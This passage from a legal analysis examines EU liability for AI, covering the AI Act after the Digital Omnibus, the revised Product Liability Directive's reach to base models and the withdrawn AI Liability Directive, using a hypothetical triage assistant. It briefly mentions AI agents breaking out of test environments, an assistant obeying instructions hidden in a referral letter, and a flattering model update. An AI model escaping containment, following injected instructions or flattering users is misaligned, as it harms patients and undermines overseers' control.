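
The Act gives most of the work to system providers. Before the software company sells the triage assistant, it must manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation and instructions, build in logging and human oversight, and test accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system with thirteen prescribed elements, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU database. In the declaration of conformity, it takes sole responsibility for the system, including the model it bought. The hospital mostly carries out what the software company has planned.

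The description is more accurate for what happens after the sale. The hospital has to supervise the assistant every day, notice when something is wrong and decide whether to switch it off. It has no access to the model or the developer's evaluations, and it learns about the model's limits from the software company, which may know little itself. Breaching the deployer's duties in Article 26 carries the same maximum fine as breaching a provider's duties. The Omnibus may shift more of the burden onto deployers. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product rules, such as those for medical devices, already protect people as well as the Act does, and it may then limit the duties that overlap. It can limit most of the provider's obligations this way, but none of the deployer's under Article 26.

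The Act gives model developers few duties to prevent ordinary errors in their models, which is a stronger criticism than calling it "deployer-focused". The developer is often the only company able to correct these errors, yet the Act mainly requires it to supply information, and to control only the largest risks.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Parliament and Council therefore postponed the rules by sixteen months for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage, and by a year for AI in regulated products. The law that made this change, the Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date.

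| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty; first bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over model developers; most transparency duties; right to complain |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems for sexual images made without consent and for child abuse material; machine-readable marking for generative systems sold before August 2026 |
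| 2 August 2027 | Duties for base models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The triage assistant may fall under two of these dates: December 2027, because emergency triage is a listed use, and August 2028, because the assistant may also be a medical device. The article on dates has no rule for this overlap. The earlier date seems the better reading, since the listed use makes the assistant high-risk whether or not it is a medical device. Either way, the revised Product Liability Directive will apply to new products well before the high-risk rules do.

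Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type. If the software company sells its first assistant in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private hospitals for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, and those hospitals will have no Article 26 duties for it. It is unclear whether a new version of the base model counts as a significant change in the assistant's design. The software company may not have touched its own code, but the part that produces the ratings is new. The better interpretation is probably that it does count, at least if the ratings change noticeably.

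### Who enforces the Act

For the first year that model developers' duties applied, the Commission could not fine developers who ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if these are not enough, to evaluate a model through its interface or its source code. It can require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For intentional or negligent breaches it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, an exemption that became contentious after AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026.

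Only the Commission can enforce the model duties, although a national authority can ask it to act. A software company that receives inadequate documentation has the right to lodge a reasoned complaint against the developer. The provision does not give this right to the hospital or the patient, who would have to go through a national authority.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a model developer, or another company in its group, builds on the developer's own model. Medical devices and other regulated products are among the exceptions. For a triage assistant built on another firm's model, a national authority supervises the software company and the hospital, while the Commission supervises the model's developer. An inquiry into the asthma error would probably need both authorities, and each could compel answers only from the parties it supervises.

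### Complaints, explanations and fines, but no damages

Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a particular outcome.

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on a listed high-risk system, if the decision affects the person significantly and the person considers it harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The asthma patient could learn that the nurse relied on the assistant's rating. He could hardly learn why the model produced it, because the hospital does not know and the right does not extend to the software company or the developer. He probably cannot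 use the right yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, although Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

The highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for banned practices. Providers and deployers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving false information to the authorities. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a software company with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000 for a faulty triage assistant. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face no fine. The Act sets no EU-wide maximum for breaches of the fundamental rights assessment or the duty to explain, which leaves penalties for them largely to national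 law.

When an authority sets a fine, it considers the damage people have suffered and anything the company has done to mitigate it. A company that compensates the patient early may therefore pay a lower fine, but the Act does not empower the authority to order compensation.

Collective lawsuits come closest to providing financial compensation. Since 27 July 2026, the EU's directive on representative actions has covered the Act. The directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers. They can ask a court to stop an infringement, and can seek compensation only where other EU or national law provides for it. This could help if one flaw in a base model injures hundreds of people in the same way, since they could share the cost of proving it. Job applicants rejected by a recruitment tool would probably not count as consumers.

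The Act does not change existing compensation rights. Article 2 preserves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety, and the preamble confirms that people keep their rights and remedies under existing EU law, expressly including compensation for defective products. Complying with the Act does not protect a company against such a claim. Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people, so a CE marking cannot prove that a triage assistant was safe. A breach of the Act can serve as evidence in a claim under national fault law, equality law or data protection law, but the right to damages has to come from those laws.

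## 2022 to 2026: the revised Product Liability Directive and how it reaches a base model

The asthma patient's best chance of compensation is a strict liability claim under product liability law. The Commission proposed a replacement for the 1985 directive in September 2022, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 23 October 2024. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, keeps the basic 1985 rule but changes what counts as a product, whom victims can sue and how they can prove their case.

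The new rules apply to products that companies place on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The first official version said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap, and the Official Journal published the correction in May 2026. An assistant that reached the hospital before the cut-off stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone in 2029, unless a substantial modification has made it a new product in the meantime. The cut-off is harder to apply to software than to physical goods sold one at a time, because an assistant on the software company's servers may serve every customer from one copy. The directive does not settle whether a hospital that signs up for such an assistant in 2027 receives a new product or one that was already on the market.

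### Software as a product, and its manufacturer

Article 4 adds software to the definition of a product. Under the preamble, software counts however it is supplied, whether it runs on a hospital computer, runs in the cloud or is rented as a service. The preamble lists AI systems as an example of software, and courts should treat providers of AI systems, as the AI Act defines them, as manufacturers. The triage assistant is therefore a product, and the company that sells it is its manufacturer.

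The company might still argue that a rating is only information, which the preamble excludes. In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. But the nurse received the output of a program that had processed the patient's measurements for a medical purpose, rather than a text that somebody had written. According to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution", which describes the assistant well. The company's argument would be stronger for a general chatbot that someone asks about asthma at home, since its answers look more like an article.

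A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or presents it under their own name. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer and the authorised representative, a person in the EU whom the manufacturer has mandated in writing to perform certain tasks. A distributor is liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. These rules matter for base models because many leading developers are American or Chinese. The AI Act requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative for their general-purpose models, and a victim could argue that this representative is liable under the directive too, even if it was hired to handle correspondence with the AI Office.

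### Is a base model a product or a component?

The directive does not mention AI models. A developer that only sells access to a base model could argue from this omission that liability stops at the company that turned the model into a system. The AI Act's definition of "placing on the market" names general-purpose AI models beside AI systems (European Union, 2024), so the legislators could have named models in the directive too. The developer could add that a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it, and that the preamble excludes the content of digital files and "mere source code". A developer that answers queries through an interface also never hands the model over, and the directive does not apply to services as such.

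The arguments that the directive covers base models seem stronger. The preamble introduces its list of software with "such as", so the list is not complete. The German Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government's bill to implement the directive, explains that neither the bill nor the directive defines software, which leaves both open to new technology. Negotiators agreed on the directive in December 2023, within days of the deal that gave base models their own rules in the AI Act, so the directive's failure to mention them may be due more to timing than to a decision. A base model is a file that does nothing until a computer runs it, but so is every program. The exclusion of digital content fits films and e-books, which people watch or read, much better than a model that is computing answers on a server. The objection about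 services is also weak, because the preamble expressly includes software that customers use as a service.

The patient can usually avoid this argument, because the model is a component of the triage assistant whether a court regards it as software or as a service. Under Article 4, components can be intangible and include related services, which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The triage assistant cannot rate patients without its model. The AI Act's preamble also calls models essential components of AI systems. The Bundesregierung gives the similar example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. The victim can sue both the carmaker and the company behind the service, provided the carmaker agreed to the connection.

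Under Article 8, the maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to its integration. The software company chose the model and connected it to the assistant, so the dispute is likely to be only about whether the model was defective and whether it made the assistant defective.

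Whether the model is also a product in its own right matters in less common cases. Suppose the software company lets each hospital connect a model of its choice. Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible or by recommending certain brands. The software company would not then be liable for a flaw in the model the hospital picked, and the patient could sue the model's developer only if the model itself is a product. Whether the model is a product also affects what the patient has to prove.

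Many assistants sold in 2027 will run on models that were already on the market in 2026. The new rules clearly apply to the company selling the assistant, but the model's developer could argue that its model is an older product and falls under the 1985 directive. The new directive does not address this. The date the assistant went on the market probably decides which directive applies, since Article 8 makes a component's maker liable for harm done by the finished product.

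### Models that anyone can download

Article 2 excludes free and open-source software if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on. Many downloadable models fit this description only partly, because their developers publish the parameters but not the training code or data, and some licences forbid certain uses.

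Much depends on what counts as commercial. Supplying software is commercial if it is done for a price or in exchange for personal data, unless the data are used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Placing software in a public repository is not commercial in itself, and non-profit organisations are in principle exempt. A university that publishes a model therefore faces little risk of liability. It is less clear whether a company is liable if it gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services. Supply without payment can still be commercial, and the preamble mentions products handed out in sponsoring campaigns. The company would argue that it received no money or data for the model. A court may well consider how closely the free model is connected with the paid business.

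If the exclusion applies, the software company that builds the free model into its assistant, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. Unlike the AI Act's exemption for open models, the exclusion covers even the most capable models if they come from a non-commercial source.

### What makes a triage assistant defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public at large may expect, and a court has to consider all the circumstances. Several of these favour the patient. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so counts against it, and a tool for finding urgent patients arguably has that purpose. The manufacturer also has to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration, so the company is not necessarily excused because a tired nurse trusted the rating. A warning cannot make an otherwise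 defective product safe, so even if the AI Act obliges the software company to mention the weakness with asthma in its instructions, doing so would not protect it from the patient's claim.

The court must also take into account a product's ability to go on learning after the sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. This addresses the concern behind Parliament's 2017 resolution that nobody would be responsible for a machine that learns. Weak cybersecurity can also be a defect. If an attacker hides instructions in a referral letter and the assistant follows them, the patient can argue that it should have resisted them. Under Article 13, neither the attacker's part in the harm nor carelessness by the hospital reduces what the company owes the patient.

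The directive sets no error rate above which a product is defective. Courts will have to decide whether to compare the assistant with an average triage nurse, with competing software or with its own results for other conditions. A comparison with competitors will not be enough on its own, because Article 7 forbids calling a product defective solely because a better one exists. Under the same rule, a developer's release of an improved model does not by itself prove that the old version was defective.

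The claim against the developer requires a separate finding that the model itself was defective. The developer will say that it sold a general tool that nobody could expect to recognise failing breathing. That defence is credible for a model with no connection to medicine, but much weaker if the developer advertises the model for health care or knows that it has medical companies as customers, because foreseeable use is part of the test.

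Under the preamble, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Every hospital with the same version of the triage assistant runs the same software, so one patient's successful claim could make the next much easier. The finding would probably not extend to another company's assistant built on the same model, because that is a different product. If the model itself counted as a product, claimants could argue that all these assistants contain copies from one series. When a flaw affects thousands of products, this may be the most valuable consequence of treating the model as a product.

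### Evidence and presumptions

The patient starts with his medical records and perhaps the rating. Under Article 9, once he has given the court enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, it must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The defendant may have to compile new documents, and the court can demand a version that an outsider can understand. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearing. The software company has a corresponding right to evidence from the patient.

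The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so if the patient sues only the software company, he may never see the developer's tests of the model. That is a good reason to sue the developer too, even if the software company can afford to pay him.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the patient but requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

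- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required;
- the patient shows that the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A wrong triage rating is seldom so clear, since every method of triage makes mistakes. Advice that a man who can hardly speak should wait two days comes close, however. If the defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

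Under a broader rule, if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal link with the harm, is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how the AI works or why that makes their case hard to prove. An expert could give the assistant a few dozen invented asthma cases and count the dangerous ratings, much as researchers have done with ChatGPT Health. That may be enough to show that a defect is likely, and it is far cheaper than explaining what happens inside the model. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

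The presumptions are weaker against the model developer. They cover the defect of "the product" and the link between that defect and the damage. A component's maker, however, is liable only if its component was defective and made the product defective, and no presumption mentions this step. If the developer refuses to hand over its tests, the rule, read literally, requires the court to presume only that the assistant was defective, which the developer may be willing to concede. If the model is itself a product, the court can presume the model's defect directly. A court could also read "product" as including components, because the presumption exists to make defendants disclose evidence and would otherwise give a component maker little reason to do so. That reading seems more sensible, but developers can argue against it from the wording.

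The patient has three years to sue from the day he knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the liable company's identity. His right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. The AI Act requires the assistant's logs to be kept for only six months, so they may be gone long before these deadlines.

### A year or more without the high-risk rules

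The presumption based on safety requirements was meant to link the directive to the AI Act. If the software company had not tested the assistant's accuracy or built in logging, as the Act requires for high-risk systems, the patient could prove the omission and the court would presume a defect. But the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, so the directive applies almost a year before the high-risk rules for listed uses and almost twenty months before those for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, a company cannot breach the duties that would trigger the presumption, and the exemption for systems already on the market will prolong the gap for many products.

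The presumption still has some use in the meantime. If the triage assistant is a medical device, it must already meet the EU's safety rules for such devices, and a breach can trigger the presumption now. The EU's general product safety rules cover many consumer products. The patient can also rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, which does not depend on the AI Act. The delay weakens his claim against the software company but does not defeat it. The delay probably matters most for AI tools outside the older safety laws, where the Act would have supplied the only specific requirements.

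The duties of model developers, by contrast, already apply to newer models. Under Article 10, a breach can trigger the presumption only if the duty is a mandatory product safety requirement that protects against the kind of damage the victim suffered. The copyright policy and the summary of training content have nothing to do with injuries. The duty to inform system providers about a model's limitations is a better candidate, because they need this information to build safe products. If the developer knew that its model underrated asthma and did not tell them, the patient could argue that the missing information is like a missing safety instruction. The developer would answer that the duty concerns its paperwork, not the model's properties, and exists so that other companies can comply with the Act.

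The duties for the most capable models are closer to safety law, since they include testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity. If attackers tampered with a badly protected model and the altered model then injured people, a court could reasonably apply the presumption. The asthma error is probably not a systemic risk, so these duties probably do not cover it. The code of practice is voluntary, so breaching it does not by itself trigger the presumption either. Even if a developer has breached a real safety duty, the patient must still show that the breach makes the assistant, or the model as a product, non-compliant. The presumption will therefore be a strong tool against system providers from December 2027, but it may not work against the developers of the models they use.

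If the Commission ordered a developer to restrict or withdraw a model for safety reasons, the order could help a claimant, because the court would have to consider it when judging whether the model was defective. The order alone would not create a presumption of defectiveness.

### The defences

Article 11 lists the defences to liability. The most important one for a model developer is the defence for component makers. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the developer.

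For the triage assistant, the developer would point to what the software company added, such as its prompts, its filters and the decision to use a general model for emergencies. If the model alone rates the asthma cases correctly and the errors appear only with the software company's prompts, the defence should succeed. If the model makes the same mistake without them, the developer can hardly blame the assistant's design. In many cases, the model will have a weakness that a better filter would have caught, and the directive does not specify whether the defence works when the design was only part of the cause. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, it has a reason to test the model with and without the prompts and show the results.

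The defence that a defect arose only after the product reached the market is now much weaker for software. Article 11 removes it if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a related service, as long as this was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or consents to someone else supplying them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers therefore cannot avoid liability for a harmful update, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o, by proving that the original release was sound. If the software company lets the developer replace the model inside the assistant, it has consented to the change and is also liable for a resulting defect, even if it did not create or foresee it.

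The state-of-knowledge defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company itself knew. For a product still under the manufacturer's control, the preamble refers to knowledge during the whole period of control, so a defect that researchers learn to detect in 2028 can defeat the defence even if nobody could have found it in 2027. A defect can be discoverable even if no one can explain it, so developers can't rely on the defence merely because no one fully understands how large models work. A simple set of test cases reveals the asthma error, for example. The defence should be more useful for failures that appear only in rare combinations of circumstances.

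The manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect. This will seldom help, because the law does not require defects such as an assistant underrating asthma. The victim's own negligence can reduce the compensation, for example if he failed to install a safety update on a health app he used at home.

### Joint liability and recourse

Article 12 makes the software company and the developer jointly liable if both are responsible for the harm. Neither can limit or exclude its liability to the injured person by contract, and national law cannot cap it. The ban on caps matters when many products share a flaw. The German government's bill abolishes the ceiling that German law had set on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injuries.

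Article 14 confirms the right of recourse but leaves its terms to national law. The German bill divides the loss according to the circumstances, above all who mainly caused the harm. The software company would therefore have to show how much of the asthma error came from the model, and it could not rely on the presumptions that helped the patient.

Article 12 also contains a special rule for small software makers. A company that builds their software into its product cannot recover compensation it has paid from them if it waived that right in a contract and the software maker was a micro or small enterprise when its component reached the market. The EU defines these as enterprises with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or balance sheet total, counting partner and linked companies. The leading model developers are far too large to qualify. The rule protects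 a five-person firm that supplies a speech recognition module to a maker of hospital software, but not one that builds its product on a large developer's model. Larger developers have to rely on ordinary contractual caps on recourse.

### When a deployer becomes liable as a manufacturer

A hospital that only uses the assistant is not liable under the directive, although the patient can still sue it for negligence or breach of contract. The hospital becomes a manufacturer if it presents the assistant as its own product under its own name, or if it develops an AI tool for its own use, for instance by having its IT department build a triage program on a purchased model. The activity has to be commercial, but the preamble includes products made for a publicly funded service, so a public hospital would probably still be covered.

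Article 8 also makes liable anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. A hospital that retrains the assistant on its own records without the software company's consent could meet this test. It could then escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part its change did not affect. This is practical for a machine with a new motor, but retraining can change the behaviour of a whole model, and the hospital may be unable to prove that any part of it stayed the same.

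The AI Act and the directive may treat a hospital differently if its nurses paste symptoms into a general chatbot. Under the Act, the new purpose can make the hospital a provider once the high-risk rules apply. Under the directive, a substantial modification requires a change to the product, and the hospital has only used an unchanged product for another task. However, according to the directive's preamble, courts should treat AI system providers "within the meaning of" the Act as manufacturers, which might include a hospital that the Act turns into a provider. A preamble cannot extend the articles, so the narrower reading, in which the hospital is not a manufacturer, seems safer. The company behind the chatbot would remain the manufacturer, and the dispute would be about whether it should have foreseen such use.

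### What the directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim, along with those who take over their rights, such as an insurer that has paid for the patient's care. Article 6 covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive does not cover:

- losses of companies and other organisations, such as the hospital's cost of re-examining its patients;
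- property that the owner uses only for business;
- data that someone uses for professional purposes, even if not only for those;
- damage to the defective product itself;
- pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy, unless they come with damage that the directive covers.

Bias can still be evidence in a claim for injury. If the assistant underrates women's symptoms and a woman is injured as a result, she can use the bias to help show that the assistant was defective. But many high-risk uses in the AI Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, mostly cause harms of the excluded kinds, so strict product liability will rarely help anyone harmed by them, whatever courts decide about base models.

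### National laws

EU member states must write the revised Product Liability Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. As of August 2026, most had not finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
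| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since adopted its law. The Bundestag, the German parliament, passed it in October, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), and it applies from 9 December. Austria published a draft for consultation, which ended on 12 November. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

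Victims can lose their claim if their country is late in writing the directive into national law. A private person cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company, so a patient in a country without the new law would have to sue under the old one. The court must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording permits. That might let it treat software as a product, but probably not apply the new presumptions. A victim who loses money because the state was late can in principle claim damages from the state, but that requires another lawsuit.

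Member states may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows them to. National laws should therefore treat AI in much the same way, and they may add little about base models. The German bill's provisions, for example, cover software in general without naming AI systems or models, and its general explanation mentions only makers of AI systems. German courts will have to decide how the law applies to model developers from the same definitions of software, component and related service as courts in other member states.

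Some differences between national laws remain. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a flaw could not have been discovered given the state of knowledge, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer that could not have found a flaw might therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Finland and Sweden have also drafted the rule on excessive difficulties in less demanding terms, which could make it easier for the asthma patient to rely on likelihood instead of proof. The directive does not expressly permit that variation, and courts may have to decide whether it is lawful. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions in the same article, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker in *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*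 (2026).

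## 2022 to 2025: the AI Liability Directive, the attempt to extend it to base models, and its withdrawal

Product liability law excludes many kinds of loss, and it does not apply to a hospital that merely uses an AI system carelessly. In those cases the victim has to prove fault under national law. To make such claims easier, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, together with the revised Product Liability Directive.

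The proposal covered every kind of victim and every kind of damage that national law compensates. A company could have relied on it, and so could a job applicant who lost out because of a biased recruitment tool. But it would have changed only the rules of evidence and would not have created a new right to compensation. National law would still have decided what counts as fault, which losses deserve compensation and how to divide liability among several wrongdoers.

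The Commission thought the ordinary burden of proof was too heavy when a careless act causes damage through an AI system, because the claimant has to show how the act led the system to a particular output. Parliament had asked for strict liability in 2020. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics also supported it in a public consultation, along with compulsory insurance, but most businesses thought it disproportionate. The Commission decided to ease the burden of proof first and planned to reconsider strict liability five years after the directive's rules took effect.

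The evidence for the directive was thin. The European Commission conceded in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) that no court case had yet raised the problem, since most of the AI systems likely to cause it were not yet on the market. An annex used the European vacuum cleaner market to illustrate the economic effects. The Commission estimated that its plan would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, rated the draft "positive with reservations" in *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

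### Disclosure of evidence

Article 3 would have let courts order a provider or a deployer (the draft's "user") to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that may have caused damage. The asthma patient could have sought such an order before suing anyone, provided the software company or the hospital had refused his request for the evidence and he gave the court enough facts to make a claim plausible. Once he had sued, the court could also have ordered disclosure from a provider or deployer that was not a defendant, but only if he had made every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. The limits on disclosure, including the protection of trade secrets, were much the same as in the product liability rules.

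The proposal's clearest advantage over the product liability rules was access to evidence before a lawsuit. Under those rules, a claimant can ask for disclosure only once proceedings have begun. The logs might have shown the patient whether the assistant or the nurse made the mistake, and so whom to sue. But read literally, the draft let only people who had already sued ask the court to preserve evidence, and by then the six-month minimum for keeping logs might have run out.

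If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, though the defendant could have rebutted this. A company that turned down the patient's private request would have faced no such presumption. In the Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States* (2024), Austria pointed out that a company that defied an order before the lawsuit began also seemed to escape the presumption, even if the patient later sued it.

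### The presumption of causation

Article 4 concerned one step in the chain of causation, from the defendant's fault to what the AI system produced or failed to produce. The court would have had to presume this step if three conditions were met:

- the defendant breached a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
- it was reasonably likely that the breach influenced the output;
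- the output gave rise to the damage.

The claimant would have had to prove the first and third conditions, unless the court had already presumed the breach because the defendant withheld evidence. Breaching a purely administrative duty, such as a duty to file documents with an authority, would not have triggered the presumption.

For providers of high-risk systems, only breaches of certain requirements in the AI Act counted. The patient would have had to show that the software company:

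- trained or tested the assistant on data that did not meet the quality criteria;
- failed to make the assistant transparent enough for its users;
- designed it in a way that prevented effective human oversight;
- failed to make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure;
- or did not immediately correct, withdraw or recall it when necessary.

The court also had to consider what the company had done to manage risks, so a well-documented decision to accept a risk could have helped its defence.

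The draft named two breaches by deployers. One was failing to use or monitor the system according to the instructions, or to suspend it when appropriate. The other was feeding it data irrelevant to its purpose. According to the preamble, a breach of other duties under EU or national law could also establish a deployer's fault. Belgium asked why providers could be faulted only for the listed breaches when this was apparently not true of deployers. A hospital could therefore have faced a wider range of allegations than the company that designed the assistant.

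Even when the claimant met the conditions, a defendant could have avoided the presumption for a high-risk system by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link without it. Austria wondered whether a company could remove the presumption by obeying a disclosure order. If so, the patient might have received technical files but lost the rule meant to spare him from interpreting them. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found proof excessively difficult. People who used AI privately would have faced it only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to.

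### What the asthma patient would still have had to prove

Suppose the patient sues the software company, and his expert tests the assistant on invented asthma cases and finds that it underrates most of them. That could show a lack of appropriate accuracy, and the court would presume that this influenced the patient's own rating. But the test already makes that link fairly obvious. The presumption would have helped him more if the breach had been further from the output, for instance if the company had trained the assistant on records with hardly any asthma patients. He could then have proved the gap in the data without showing how it changed his rating.

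He would still have had to prove that the rating caused his brain damage, by showing that the nurse would have called a doctor if the assistant had recognised the emergency, and that treatment would have come in time. The Netherlands doubted that claimants could prove this link even in simpler cases. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The owner can hardly tell whether the software failed to recognise the chair, or recognised it and the steering failed. The Dutch government wanted the presumption to cover every step from the fault to the damage.

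In a claim against the hospital, the patient might have proved that the nurse left out a measurement that the instructions required, and the court could have presumed that the omission affected the rating. A failure to monitor the assistant would have been harder for the patient to use. Belgium objected that monitoring usually begins after the system has produced an output, so the hospital could easily show that better monitoring would not have changed that output. This is right about a first error, but if the hospital had ignored a month of dangerous ratings, it should arguably have switched the assistant off before the patient arrived.

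The patient's claim might not have come under the directive. According to the preamble, the directive did not need to cover damage that followed from a human assessment and a human act when the AI system had only given information or advice. Here, the assistant advises and the nurse sends the man home. His lawyer could answer that the nurse assessed nothing and only copied the rating, but the hospital and the software company would both have had reason to say otherwise. Belgium warned that the rule invited organisations to have people rubber-stamp the machine's output. *AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023) raises the same problem outside medicine, asking who should compensate a victim of discrimination by a decision-making tool that a human resources professional was supervising: the developer, the company that bought the tool or the professional.

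The Commission justified the exclusion by arguing that a human decision is no harder to trace when the person has consulted a computer first. That holds for a nurse who weighs the advice, but it is much less convincing for one who sees eighty patients in a shift and has learned that the assistant is usually right. Since human oversight is one of the AI Act's main safeguards for high-risk systems, the exclusion could have covered many of the cases the Commission had designed the presumption for.

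### Why the model developer stood largely outside the text

The Commission wrote the proposal while its draft AI Act still had no separate duties for model developers. Article 3 of the proposal therefore covered only providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and others with a provider's duties. A developer that only sold access to its model was in none of these groups, so a court could not have used the article to order it to disclose its tests of the model.

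The presumption of causation was less restrictive. France noted that the general rule in Article 4 covered claims that involved neither a provider nor a deployer. The patient could therefore have argued that the developer was careless under national law because it knew of the weakness with asthma and told nobody, and that its silence influenced the rating. But to prove what the developer knew, he would probably have needed its internal tests, which Article 3 did not cover. National law might have given him access, but the directive was meant to help people whose national law did not.

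Once the AI Act was final, the European Commission's *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024) replaced "users" with "deployers" in the draft directive and added the duty to monitor a high-risk system as a separate ground for the presumption, but it did not add model developers. In a companion paper, the European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024), officials stressed that a general-purpose model is not itself an AI system. They asked the governments whether the model duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act should count for the presumption, but took no position on whether to amend the text.

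Their own analysis pointed towards leaving the duties out. They described the duties as "safeguarding societal interests rather than addressing individual harm", and a duty that does not directly protect individuals could not trigger the presumption. This reasoning is doubtful for the information that developers must give system providers, as it is under the similar presumption in the Product Liability Directive, because the same paper says this information ensures proper use and reduces risks.

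The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted to go much further. Its paper *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) called for strict liability for general-purpose AI systems to encourage providers to innovate safely. This would have changed the directive from one about evidence into one about who pays.

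### Hacker's critique of the two proposals

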